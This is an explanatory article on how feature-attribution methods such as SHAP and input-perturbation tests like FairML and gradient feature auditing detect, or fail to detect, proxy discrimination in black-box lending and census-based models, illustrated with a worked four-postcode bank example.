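# Whether feature-attribution explanations detect proxy discrimination in black-box models

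## What proxy discrimination is and what an audit can ask

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of groups that results from basing decisions on information that stands in for a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law restricts decisions. A proxy is any input, or combination of inputs, that predicts such an attribute wholly or in part. The standard example is redlining, the refusal of loans or insurance to whole neighbourhoods. In the United States, these were typically neighbourhoods where Black people lived. A lender can redline without recording anyone's race, because in a segregated city the address predicts it.

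Machine learning can produce the same result without anybody planning it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan records that omit skin colour. The system links one postcode with frequent defaults, and the bank turns down applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, those refusals harm one racial group. A company could also use the postcode on purpose to hide a rule about ethnicity, but accidental cases are probably more common, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025).

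Something close to redlining appears in current insurance prices. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) compared quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer quoted higher premiums in minority postcodes than in white postcodes of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. Because the data describe postcodes rather than individual customers, Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of their method, not a judgment of any one company.

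Outside auditors usually work with a black-box model, which they can query but not inspect. They often use feature-importance scores, especially SHAP, which divides each prediction among the model's inputs. The alternative is a dependence test, in which the auditor alters inputs, queries the model again and measures the change in its output. Whether either tool detects proxy discrimination depends first on what the term means, and people use it in several ways.

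### Capacity and use

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) found that existing definitions combine a few relationships between the proxy, the protected attribute and the model's output. Capacity is how accurately the proxy can recreate the protected attribute. Proxy use means that the proxy's value helps cause the output. Tschantz would not call a feature a proxy without some capacity, and there is generally no proxy discrimination without use. Other relationships strengthen the charge but are not required, such as the model making no use of the protected attribute itself, or its outputs being associated with that attribute (bottom-line impact).

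Definitions differ in which of these relationships they require and in whether one must cause another. As Tschantz reads them, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only when the feature is useful because of its capacity. Tschantz does not settle on a single definition and treats the term as a name for a cluster of concerns, and the case for applying it is stronger when more of the relationships hold.

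An example shows why capacity and use need separating. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that serves four postcodes, two white (w1 and w2) and two Black (b1 and b2). The bank knows how interested each applicant is in a loan, and interest is unrelated to race. To make the example numerical, suppose that each postcode has the same number of applicants, all of one race, and that half of those in each postcode are keen.

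| The bank approves | Race entry affects the decision | Postcode affects the decision | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white applicants | yes | no | 100% | 0% |
| w1 and w2 | no | yes | 100% | 0% |
| w1 and b1 | no | yes | 50% | 50% |
| keen applicants from w1 and w2, reluctant ones from b1 and b2 | no | yes | 50% | 50% |

Postcode can fully predict race under all four rules. Under the rule that approves w1 and b1 (the suburbs, say), the bank uses the postcode but not the racial information in it. An auditor who notices that postcode predicts race and that decisions depend on postcode will suspect this harmless rule as readily as the redlining rule above it. The last rule disguises discrimination by matching approval rates across races while making offers to the Black applicants least likely to take them up.

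Datta and colleagues separate these cases by looking inside the program for an intermediate step that both predicts race and affects the output. They also require prediction in both directions. "Postcode is w1 or w2" passes, since it gives race and race gives it back, while "postcode is w1 or b1" does not. The requirement is strict. As Tschantz notes, the number of a gym locker reveals its user's sex where changing rooms are segregated, yet sex does not reveal the locker, so the locker number as such is no proxy on this definition. (Datta and colleagues reply that one can compute a proxy from it, namely the changing room.)

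The approach also needs access to the program's code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of these intermediate steps can satisfy a set of natural conditions on proxy use if it considers only what a program computes and not how its code is written. An audit of a black-box model therefore has to use a weaker criterion than their definition.

Capacity alone is a poor test for proxies, because nearly every feature has a little of it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the US lender Upstart, proposes a cut-off based on the highest share of group members among people with any one value, or range of values, of the feature. Correlation and other averages can miss a feature that is 1 for a few group members and 0 for everyone else, though a flexible model could use it to single out those few people.

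Group size matters as well. Suppose the rule is that 95% of the people with some value must belong to the group. For a group that makes up half the population, the value must then be 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group of 3%, it must be about 614 times as common. Sharma fixes this ratio, B, and lets the cut-off T vary with the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

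When B is 19, the cut-off is 95% for the group that makes up half the population and about 37% for the group that makes up 3%. The lender decides what B should be.

### Three questions that audits run together

A feature x has direct influence on a model f if changing x alone can change the output, that is, if f(x₁, z) ≠ f(x₂, z) for some values x₁ and x₂ of the feature and some values z of the other inputs. Indirect influence is the effect that a feature's information has through its proxies. In Tschantz's example of indirect influence without direct influence, a model receives P and X₁ and outputs X₁, which is a copy of P. Changing the P entry alone doesn't change the output, but people with different values of P still get different outputs.

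The group gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions, or between their rates of favourable decisions:

gap = Pr(favourable decision | group A) − Pr(favourable decision | group B)

An auditor can ask whether the protected attribute directly influences the model's output. For the imaginary bank, this happens only where the model approves applicants because their race is recorded as white. The auditor can detect it by changing the race entry and nothing else.

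An audit can ask whether information about the protected attribute reaches the output, including through proxies. If average outputs differ between groups, it does, because the outputs are then associated with group membership. Information can also reach the output when the averages are equal, as with the bank's disguised rule, which sorts people by race even though its group gap is zero.

Querying a model cannot settle whether the resulting difference is unjustified. Datta and colleagues leave that to a "normative judgement oracle", in practice a human expert who rules on each use of a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result is associated with race, and a model predicting sickle-cell anaemia will depend on it heavily, but it would be odd to call that discrimination. Credit scores are a less comfortable case. Sharma writes that they differ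 clearly between demographic groups, yet practitioners have agreed to treat them as acceptable inputs.

Different tests can give very different results on the same data, as the Illinois premiums show. All 34 insurers failed a test of whether prices are equal once risk and geography are held constant. Huang and Hooker also tested for proxies by fitting a regression to the premiums twice, first without the protected attribute and then with it, and checking whether a rating factor's coefficient changed. If it did, the factor had partly acted as a proxy for the attribute. With the standard error formula, this test flagged none of the insurers, but that formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both fit the same premiums. After correcting for this, the change was statistically significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to matter at 16. The other 18 therefore charged minority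 postcodes more for comparable risk but did not meet this criterion for proxy discrimination.

No method for black-box models answers more than two of these questions. SHAP and tests that alter a single column mainly address which inputs the model uses. Tests that also remove a feature's information from the other columns address what information reaches the output, as does measuring the group gap directly. None of these methods addresses justification, for which legal standards vary.

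### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Deleting the attribute's column guarantees that the model does not read the attribute, but there is good evidence that information about it often still reaches the output. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier to predict people's sex from the other columns of the Adult data, a set of 1994 US census records that fairness researchers have long used as a test case. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same exercise for race gave 0.68 on newer census data, where the prediction task was employment. Because the attribute and the task both differ, these figures do not show that the newer data generally contain less information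 about protected attributes.

In another experiment, Ceccon and colleagues tested how such leakage can affect a model. They trained income classifiers on the Adult data without the sex column, after relabelling some of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners. They then compared how often the models correctly classified high-earning men and high-earning women in unaltered records. The difference was 8 percentage points with the original labels, 21 points with a fifth of the high-earning women relabelled, and 55 points with all of them relabelled. The models had therefore learned a bias against women without the sex column. The effect weakened when the researchers removed the columns most correlated with sex, one at a time, which is strong evidence that the models learned the bias through those proxies.

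Tschantz illustrates the mechanism with a toy regression in which two columns are each identical to the outcome. Ridge regression, a linear method that tends to spread weight over correlated inputs, gives each column a coefficient of 0.5. If one column is removed, the other gets a coefficient of 1 and the predictions stay the same.

Deleting the proxies as well is hard. Sharma distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal the protected attribute only in combination. A review that checks one feature at a time will miss the complex ones. Proxies also tend to carry legitimate information. Postcode, for example, may help to predict default, so a lender that drops every feature correlated with race may end up with a much less accurate model.

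### The Adult data and the ACS data

Much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from the Adult data, so its peculiarities matter. Barry Becker extracted the records from the 1994 census database. The official entry, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people over 16 with some income and working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 14 attributes are age, type of employer, a survey weight, education as a category, education as a number, marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and native country.

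Sex overlaps most clearly with relationship, whose possible values include "Husband" and "Wife", so that column almost always reveals a married person's sex. Relationship also overlaps with marital status, so a model that relies on "Husband" may be picking up marriage, sex or both. Occupation and weekly hours differ between men and women too. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but the real people it applies to all share the same value of that attribute. An explanation based on "Husband" nearly meets this definition, because almost everyone it applies to is male.

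The data have other faults. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) list missing values in about 7% of records, capital gains cut off at $99,999, outdated race categories, a survey weight of unclear meaning, and a prediction task with little social use. The income threshold may be the most serious fault. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the Current Population Survey and rebuilt a near-copy with exact incomes. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income. An ordinary logistic regression is 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, whereas the usual worry is that models do worse on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, both accuracy and the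 gap between groups changed substantially.

As a replacement, they proposed tasks built from the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger census product with compulsory participation. The income task for 2018 has 1,664,500 records and ten features, including sex, race, marital status, occupation and relationship. The default income threshold is still $50,000, but researchers can choose another. "Husband/wife" is a single code, so the relationship column no longer reveals a married person's sex. Other tasks cover employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The data cover only the United States, with every state included for the years 2014 to 2018.

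The replacement has been only partial. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) still tests a new fairness measure on both datasets. In both, the label records a person's income or job rather than a decision by a lender or employer, and cleaning the data cannot change that. Experiments on these datasets can therefore show whether a method finds information about sex or race in a model's output, but not whether a real institution would have had a good reason for using it.

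## How SHAP scores a feature's importance

SHAP is short for "Shapley additive explanations", and its rule for dividing a prediction among features comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally, some of whom may be useful only in combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. For one person, the SHAP value of feature i is

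φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. There are n features in total, and S contains |S| of them. v(S) is the model's expected output given only this person's values for the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when feature i is also known.

The first bracket is a weight. If someone reveals the person's features one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two. A SHAP value is thus the average change a feature makes over all possible orders.

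### A calculation with two features

The imaginary bank's disguised rule (approve keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant ones from Black postcodes) is a good example because neither input is informative without the other. Under this rule, the bank approves a keen applicant from w1. We count approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

The bank approves half of all applicants, so v(∅) = 0.5. Learning only that the applicant lives in w1 leaves this expectation at 0.5, since half the applicants there are keen. Learning only that the applicant is keen also leaves it at 0.5, since half of the keen applicants live in Black postcodes. The bank approves every keen applicant who lives in w1, so v({postcode, interest}) = 1.

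| Order | Change from postcode | Change from interest |
|---|---|---|
| postcode, then interest | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| interest, then postcode | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| average (SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whichever feature comes second gets all the credit, which is why Shapley averaged over the orders. For a refused applicant, both values are −0.25.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. The 14 attributes of the Adult data have 16,384 subsets, and evaluating each one takes many queries to the model. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for black-box models, therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the SHAP values by weighted linear regression. This sampling is one reason scores can vary between runs.

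### Four properties

Once v is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only way to divide it that has all four of the following properties. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains what these properties mean for a model's predictions.

- Efficiency: a person's SHAP values add up to that person's prediction minus the average prediction. In the example, 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.5.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get the same value.
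- Linearity: if a model averages the outputs of several smaller models, as a forest of decision trees does, its SHAP values are the averages of theirs.
- Null player (or "dummy"): a feature that never changes v gets zero.

Lundberg and Lee believed that requiring consistency, meaning that a feature's score can't fall when its contribution rises, made symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs that are each nearly always 0, but all three are 1 for the person whose prediction is being explained. A method that always reveals the features in the same order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives practically all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

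More importantly, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the four properties concern v, while an auditor cares about the model f. The properties carry over to f only if v is built correctly. In one example, a model adds two independent inputs, each equal to 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. When both are 2, the first gets a SHAP value of 1 − p and the second 1 − q, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the difference makes sense, because a rarer value lies further from its input's average and so moves the prediction further from the average prediction. That seems right, because SHAP measures departures from an average. The choice of v matters much more for the null-player property.

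### Filling in absent features

Most models can't run with a column missing, so an auditor computing v(S) has to fill the columns outside S with some values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways to do this, and most of the argument has been about two of them.

Interventional SHAP takes the missing entries from other people:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

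Here x_S stands for the person's own values for the features in S, and X_R for the remaining values, copied from a randomly chosen row of background data. The auditor builds many composite people by combining the two, queries the model on each and averages the outputs. Because the row is chosen without regard to the person's own values, a composite in the Adult data may be a "Husband" whose sex is female.

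Conditional SHAP fills the gaps with values typical of people who share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If S contains "Husband", the sex entry will now almost always be male.

Researchers also call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional one "observational". The word "interventional" is slightly misleading because, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, the intervention is on the model's inputs and ignores what causes what in the real world. The paper proposes another version that accounts for this, which auditors can use if they know the causal relationships between the features.

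Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that interventional and conditional SHAP agree only when the features are independent. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average, regardless of how the features are correlated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, consider the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has an average of 0. For a person whose features all equal 1, the interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, their conditional values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so each gets 2.5 when ρ = 1.

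Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the background data are part of the definition of what SHAP measures, because changing them changes v. To explain a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference person who has the same unchangeable characteristics, so that SHAP attributes the refusal only to things the applicant could change. In an audit, the same choice would be a serious mistake, because if everyone in the background data has the applicant's sex, sex gets a score of zero even when the model uses it.

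### What a score of zero means

If a model doesn't use feature i, interventional SHAP gives i a value of zero. Adding i to a set S of known features changes only an input that the model doesn't use, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and every term in Shapley's sum is zero. This is true for every person, however closely i correlates with features that the model does use. For example, if a bank's model redlines by postcode but doesn't use race as an input, race gets a SHAP value of zero.

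In practice, an auditor usually won't see any score for a protected attribute, not even zero, because SHAP scores only the columns that a model receives and the attribute is usually left out. An auditor who knows people's race from another source can add it to the analysis as an extra column, but interventional SHAP will always give that column a score of zero.

Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement of 25,535 people in a US health survey. When they added body mass index (BMI), which the model had not received, to the analysis, its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was not, because BMI correlates with features such as waist measurement. They suggest that the same approach could reveal a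 model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers had excluded, though simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

The imaginary bank shows what each version would detect. Suppose the auditor scores three columns (race, postcode and interest), whether or not the bank's rule uses them. The table gives the size of each SHAP value, which is the same for every applicant. The values are zero or positive for approved applicants and zero or negative for refused ones.

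| The bank approves | Race, interventional | Postcode, interventional | Interest, interventional | Race, conditional | Postcode, conditional | Interest, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| applicants recorded as white | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| w1 and w2 (redlining) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| w1 and b1 (harmless) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| keen from w1 and w2, reluctant from b1 and b2 (disguised) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

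Interventional SHAP identifies the one rule that reads the race entry, but it gives redlining and the harmless rule identical scores. Conditional SHAP gives those two different scores. It also gives race a small score under the disguised rule, where approval rates are equal, but it can't distinguish a bank that reads the race entry from one that redlines by postcode. In auditing terms, interventional SHAP is evidence about direct influence, while conditional SHAP mixes direct and indirect influence.

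### The dispute over which version is right

The disagreement goes back to the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional formula, which is hard to compute, and approximated it by assuming the features were independent. That assumption turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

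Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake and that the approximation had been the right quantity all along. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. The entries cause the output, whatever the causal relationships outside the computer. To learn what one entry does, an auditor should set it to a chosen value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Looking only at people who actually have that value also changes the distribution of the other entries, which mixes in their effects.

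Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. The interventional values came closer to each feature's true contribution, but this adds little to the argument because they took the true contribution to be βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the formula for interventional SHAP for these models. The experiments therefore measured how far the two versions differ and can't show which one is right.

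Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP on similar grounds and warn about fairness in particular. Even if a model doesn't use a forbidden feature, conditional SHAP may give that feature a large score and lead people to think the model is sensitive to it. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven, including sex.

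When every value in the data is unique, as exact incomes may be, knowing any one feature identifies the person. The conditional version of SHAP, applied directly to such data, then gives all the features the same score. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be, and there is no obvious right cutoff.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and suits a refused applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They tested this with a logistic regression trained on records from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version's SHAP values and set them to their averages one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was almost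 inevitable, because for this kind of model the interventional SHAP value, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly how much the log odds fall when a feature moves to its average.

Conditional SHAP is "true to the data", and Chen and colleagues recommend it when the model is only a means of learning about the world. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did. This evidence is better because the researchers knew which genes mattered without relying on either formula. But they got similar results from interventional SHAP by switching to a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, which took seconds, while the conditional calculation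 took six hours.

An audit for proxy discrimination doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it concerns one particular model, like the loan example, but whether a postcode carries information about race depends on who lives there. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes a related objection to Chen and colleagues, that being true to the model means considering it apart from the setting where people use it, which doesn't help in judging its effect on real populations.

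The non-zero score that worries Sundararajan and Najmi is what an auditor looking for proxies needs. It is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove proxy discrimination, because legitimate features can also correlate with a protected attribute. The best approach is probably to use interventional SHAP to find which features the model uses and, if the auditor has the protected attribute and enough data, conditional SHAP to find what information reaches the model's output.

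Researchers haven't agreed on which version to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both for a fairness test on US census data, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and omits the other.

### The default in current software

Most users get the interventional version by default. In version 0.52.0 of the main software package, dated 28 May 2026 in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the general-purpose tool accepts a table of background data. The standard method for tabular data fills in absent features from at most 100 rows of that table unless the user raises the limit.

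For models built from decision trees, SHAP's default setting is "auto". According to its documentation, which cites Janzing and colleagues, this means interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, the software follows the branches of each tree and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each one. A column that no tree uses gets a score of zero with either method.

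Users who want absent features to reflect correlations have to select an option for it, such as Impute, which estimates the absent values from the ones that are present. A SHAP chart that doesn't name its version is therefore most likely interventional, and a low score for race or sex in it is not evidence that the model is free of proxies.

### From one person's values to global importance

So far each score has belonged to one person. To score a feature for the whole model, auditors usually average the absolute SHAP values of m people:

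global importance of i = (1/m) Σ |φᵢ(person k)|, for k = 1 to m

The *bar plot* example in SHAP's documentation applies this definition to the Adult data and draws one bar per feature. For some classifiers, including XGBoost models, the bars are in log odds by default, so they can't be read as percentage points of approval.

Without the absolute values, the positive and negative scores would cancel out. In a linear model, the average of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) over the background population is zero. But taking absolute values also removes the sign, which shows who gains and who loses. Under redlining, postcode has an interventional SHAP value of +0.5 for every white applicant and −0.5 for every Black one. Under the harmless rule, it is +0.5 in w1 and b1 and −0.5 in w2 and b2. Anyone who saw these values next to the applicants' races could tell the rules apart, yet the global importance of postcode is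 0.5 under both. Under the disguised rule it is 0.25, so an auditor who ranked banks by the importance of postcode would investigate a bank using the harmless rule before one using the disguised rule, which discriminates.

Averaging over people hides large effects on small groups. Suppose a linear credit score takes 50 points from the 1% of applicants who have some characteristic, which could well be a proxy for a small minority. Compared with the average, those applicants lose 49.5 points and everyone else gains half a point, so the feature's global importance is 0.99. A feature that moves half the applicants up by one point and the other half down by one has an importance of 1, so the two look the same on the bar chart.

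The software also lets users rank features by the largest absolute value instead of the mean, which would expose the 50-point penalty, or draw separate bars for each group. Separate bars don't help if they still show mean absolute values, since postcode would score 0.5 for both white and Black applicants under redlining. Averaging the signed values within each race gives +0.5 for white applicants and −0.5 for Black applicants under redlining, and zero for both under the harmless rule. But it also gives zero for both under the disguised rule, because each race's approvals and refusals cancel out.

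## Tests that alter the inputs and measure the change

A dependence test measures how the model's output changes when the auditor alters the input records, so it needs no rule for dividing credit among features. The columns the auditor alters determine what the test can detect. Scrambling the race column shows whether the model uses that column. To find out whether information about race affects the output through postcodes, the auditor has to alter the postcodes too, ideally removing only what they reveal about race.

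### Altering one column

The best-known single-feature test is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The auditor measures the model's accuracy on a set of records, shuffles one column so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the column's importance. Shuffling keeps the column's values but breaks their link with the outcome and with all the other columns.

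Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, generalised this idea. Instead of accuracy, the auditor can choose any measurable property of the model's behaviour, which they call the quantity of interest, Q. The influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X is the real data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with input i replaced by random draws from that input's own distribution.

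One example is a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and the software approves 20% of women. When an auditor replaces each woman's gender entry with a random one, the number of approved women stays the same. When the auditor randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The software therefore uses lifting ability, not gender. In the United States, the company could defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

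Changing one input at a time can miss an input that matters only in combination with others. If a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor makes no difference. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also randomise sets of inputs and average each input's added effect with Shapley's formula. When the quantity of interest is the model's output for one person, this gives exactly that person's interventional SHAP values, because both methods fill the replaced entries from other people's records, and Shapley's weights are the same whether the auditor counts the features kept or the features randomised. Datta, Sen and Zick published their method a year before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP.

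The two methods miss the same proxies. If a model doesn't use a column, randomising that column can't change Q, so the column's influence is exactly zero, as is its interventional SHAP value. For example, a bank whose model redlines by postcode but doesn't use race passes a single-feature test on race.

Datta, Sen and Zick used survey data on young Americans to train four types of classifier to predict whether someone had ever been arrested, first with gender among the inputs and then without it. Gender's average influence was between 0.109 and 0.149 when it was included, and zero for all four classifiers when it was removed. Yet the logistic regression's disparity between men and women hardly changed, going from 0.298 to 0.301. The disparity changed more in the other three classifiers, rising in one, but it didn't disappear from any of them.

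The test is more useful for finding proxies when the quantity of interest is the group gap. The auditor measures the gap, randomises a column and measures the gap again. Under the imaginary bank's redlining rule, the gap is 100 percentage points, and randomising the postcodes reduces it to zero. Under the harmless rule, which approves w1 and b1, the gap is zero before and after. The test therefore distinguishes two rules that have the same global SHAP importance for postcode. The auditor needs to know the applicants' race, but the model doesn't have to receive it. On the Adult data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between the sexes.

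Randomising a proxy and measuring the change in the racial gap has two weaknesses. First, the disguised rule, which approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant ones from Black postcodes, produces no gap to attribute to postcode. Second, randomising a proxy also removes its other information, such as what a postcode reveals about the risk of default, so the measured change reflects the loss of both. A proxy can also narrow the gap. In the arrest data, drug history was correlated with race, but the model's racial gap was smaller with drug history than without it.

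### FairML: removing a feature by projection

A removal test strips the protected attribute's information from all the columns at once and tries to keep their other information. Adebayo and Kagal (2015), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, do this with an orthogonal projection. Their method is the core of FairML, a toolbox for auditing models.

They treat each column as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per person. To remove column xᵢ, they replace every other column xⱼ with

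xⱼ* = xⱼ − [(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (xᵢ · xᵢ)] xᵢ

The dot multiplies two columns entry by entry and adds up the results. The subtraction removes the part of xⱼ that is a multiple of xᵢ, leaving a column orthogonal (at right angles) to xᵢ.

For example, four applicants might have incomes of 5, 3, 3 and 1, in tens of thousands of dollars. The first two are white, coded as 1, and the other two are Black, coded as −1. Multiplying each income by the applicant's race code and adding the results gives 5 + 3 − 3 − 1 = 4. Squaring the race codes and adding them also gives 4. The formula therefore subtracts 4/4 = 1 times the race column, leaving incomes of 4, 2, 4 and 2. The average income was 4 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, and is now 3 for both. Incomes within each race still differ by 2, so the model can still use income to distinguish applicants of the same race.

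The result depends on how race is coded. If we code white as 1 and Black as 0, the same formula gives incomes of 1, −1, 3 and 1. These are orthogonal to the race column, but the average is now 0 for white people and 2 for Black people. Income therefore still predicts race, but in the opposite direction. Orthogonality guarantees a correlation of zero only if the audited column has an average of zero, so auditors should first subtract the column's average, a step missing from the published formula.

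The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Measure the model's performance, b, on the original data, using accuracy for a classifier and mean squared error for a model that predicts a number.
2. Choose a column and add nonlinear versions of it to the data, such as its logarithm, powers and exponential.
3. Delete the column and make the others orthogonal to it.
4. Run the model on the altered data and measure its performance again, b_new.
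5. Record |b − b_new| as the model's dependence on that column, and repeat for the next column.

The nonlinear versions are there because the projection removes only linear relationships. In the MIT master's thesis *FairML*, Adebayo (2016) adds sines, cosines and products of feature pairs to the list, but still describes the method as better suited to linear models.

Most of the transformations on this list add nothing when the protected attribute has only two values. Squaring a column of zeros and ones leaves it unchanged, and any other function of it only rescales the column and adds a constant. Apart from the effect of products with other features, the projection therefore only makes each feature's average equal across the two groups. For example, if every woman in a data set commutes for 30 minutes, while half the men commute for 10 minutes and half for 50, the averages are already equal.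 The projection leaves the commute column unchanged, even though each person's sex can be inferred from it.

The score |b − b_new| can miss changes in individual decisions. If altering the data turns ten wrong predictions into right ones and ten right predictions into wrong ones, the accuracy stays the same and the score is zero, although twenty people have received a different decision.

According to Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017), a blog post that introduced the Python version, the software measures the change in the model's output, whereas the paper measures the change in its performance. The software also keeps the sign of each score. It perturbs the audited column instead of deleting it, which is more practical because a fixed model usually can't run with a column missing. For nonlinear relationships, it searches step by step through possible transformations. Its scores therefore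 aren't directly comparable with the paper's |b − b_new|.

The early evidence for FairML doesn't show that it finds proxies. Adebayo generated thousands of random linear functions of 20 to 30 inputs and checked whether FairML could recover the true order of their coefficients. It did well, and the projection method did up to 15% better when it could query the function directly. But the simulation drew every input independently, so no input was a proxy for another. Projection barely changes the other columns when inputs are independent, so the method becomes close to a single-feature test.

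In the thesis, Adebayo also applied FairML to a European bank's models for setting credit limits and predicting default, using data on 400,000 customers. Gender came last in the combined rankings for both, and he concluded that an analyst would clear the bank of wrongdoing. That conclusion is too strong, because he had the bank's inputs and outputs but could not query its models, and because the combined ranking averages the projection method with three others that don't remove information about gender from the remaining columns.

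### Gradient feature auditing: making the groups look alike

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) define removing a feature more generally, as making it impossible to predict from the remaining data. Their method, gradient feature auditing, alters the data as little as possible to achieve this, then runs the unchanged model on the altered data.

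They measure predictability by the balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates within each group:

BER = (1 / number of groups) × Σ (share of the group's members that the predictor gets wrong)

Ordinary error rates are misleading when one group is much larger. If 90% of applicants are white, a predictor that labels everybody white is wrong only 10% of the time. Its balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates for the two groups, is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

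A data set is ε-obscure with respect to a feature if every possible predictor of that feature from the other columns has a BER above ε. With two groups, ε has to be below 0.5, because labelling everybody as a member of the same group always gives exactly 0.5. (Adler and colleagues suggest a value above 0.5 for this case, which no data could satisfy.) The influence of feature i on model f is then the accuracy lost by moving to the obscured data:

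influence of i = acc(X, Y, f) − acc(X∖Xᵢ, Y, f)

Y is the set of true outcomes and X∖Xᵢ is the obscured data.

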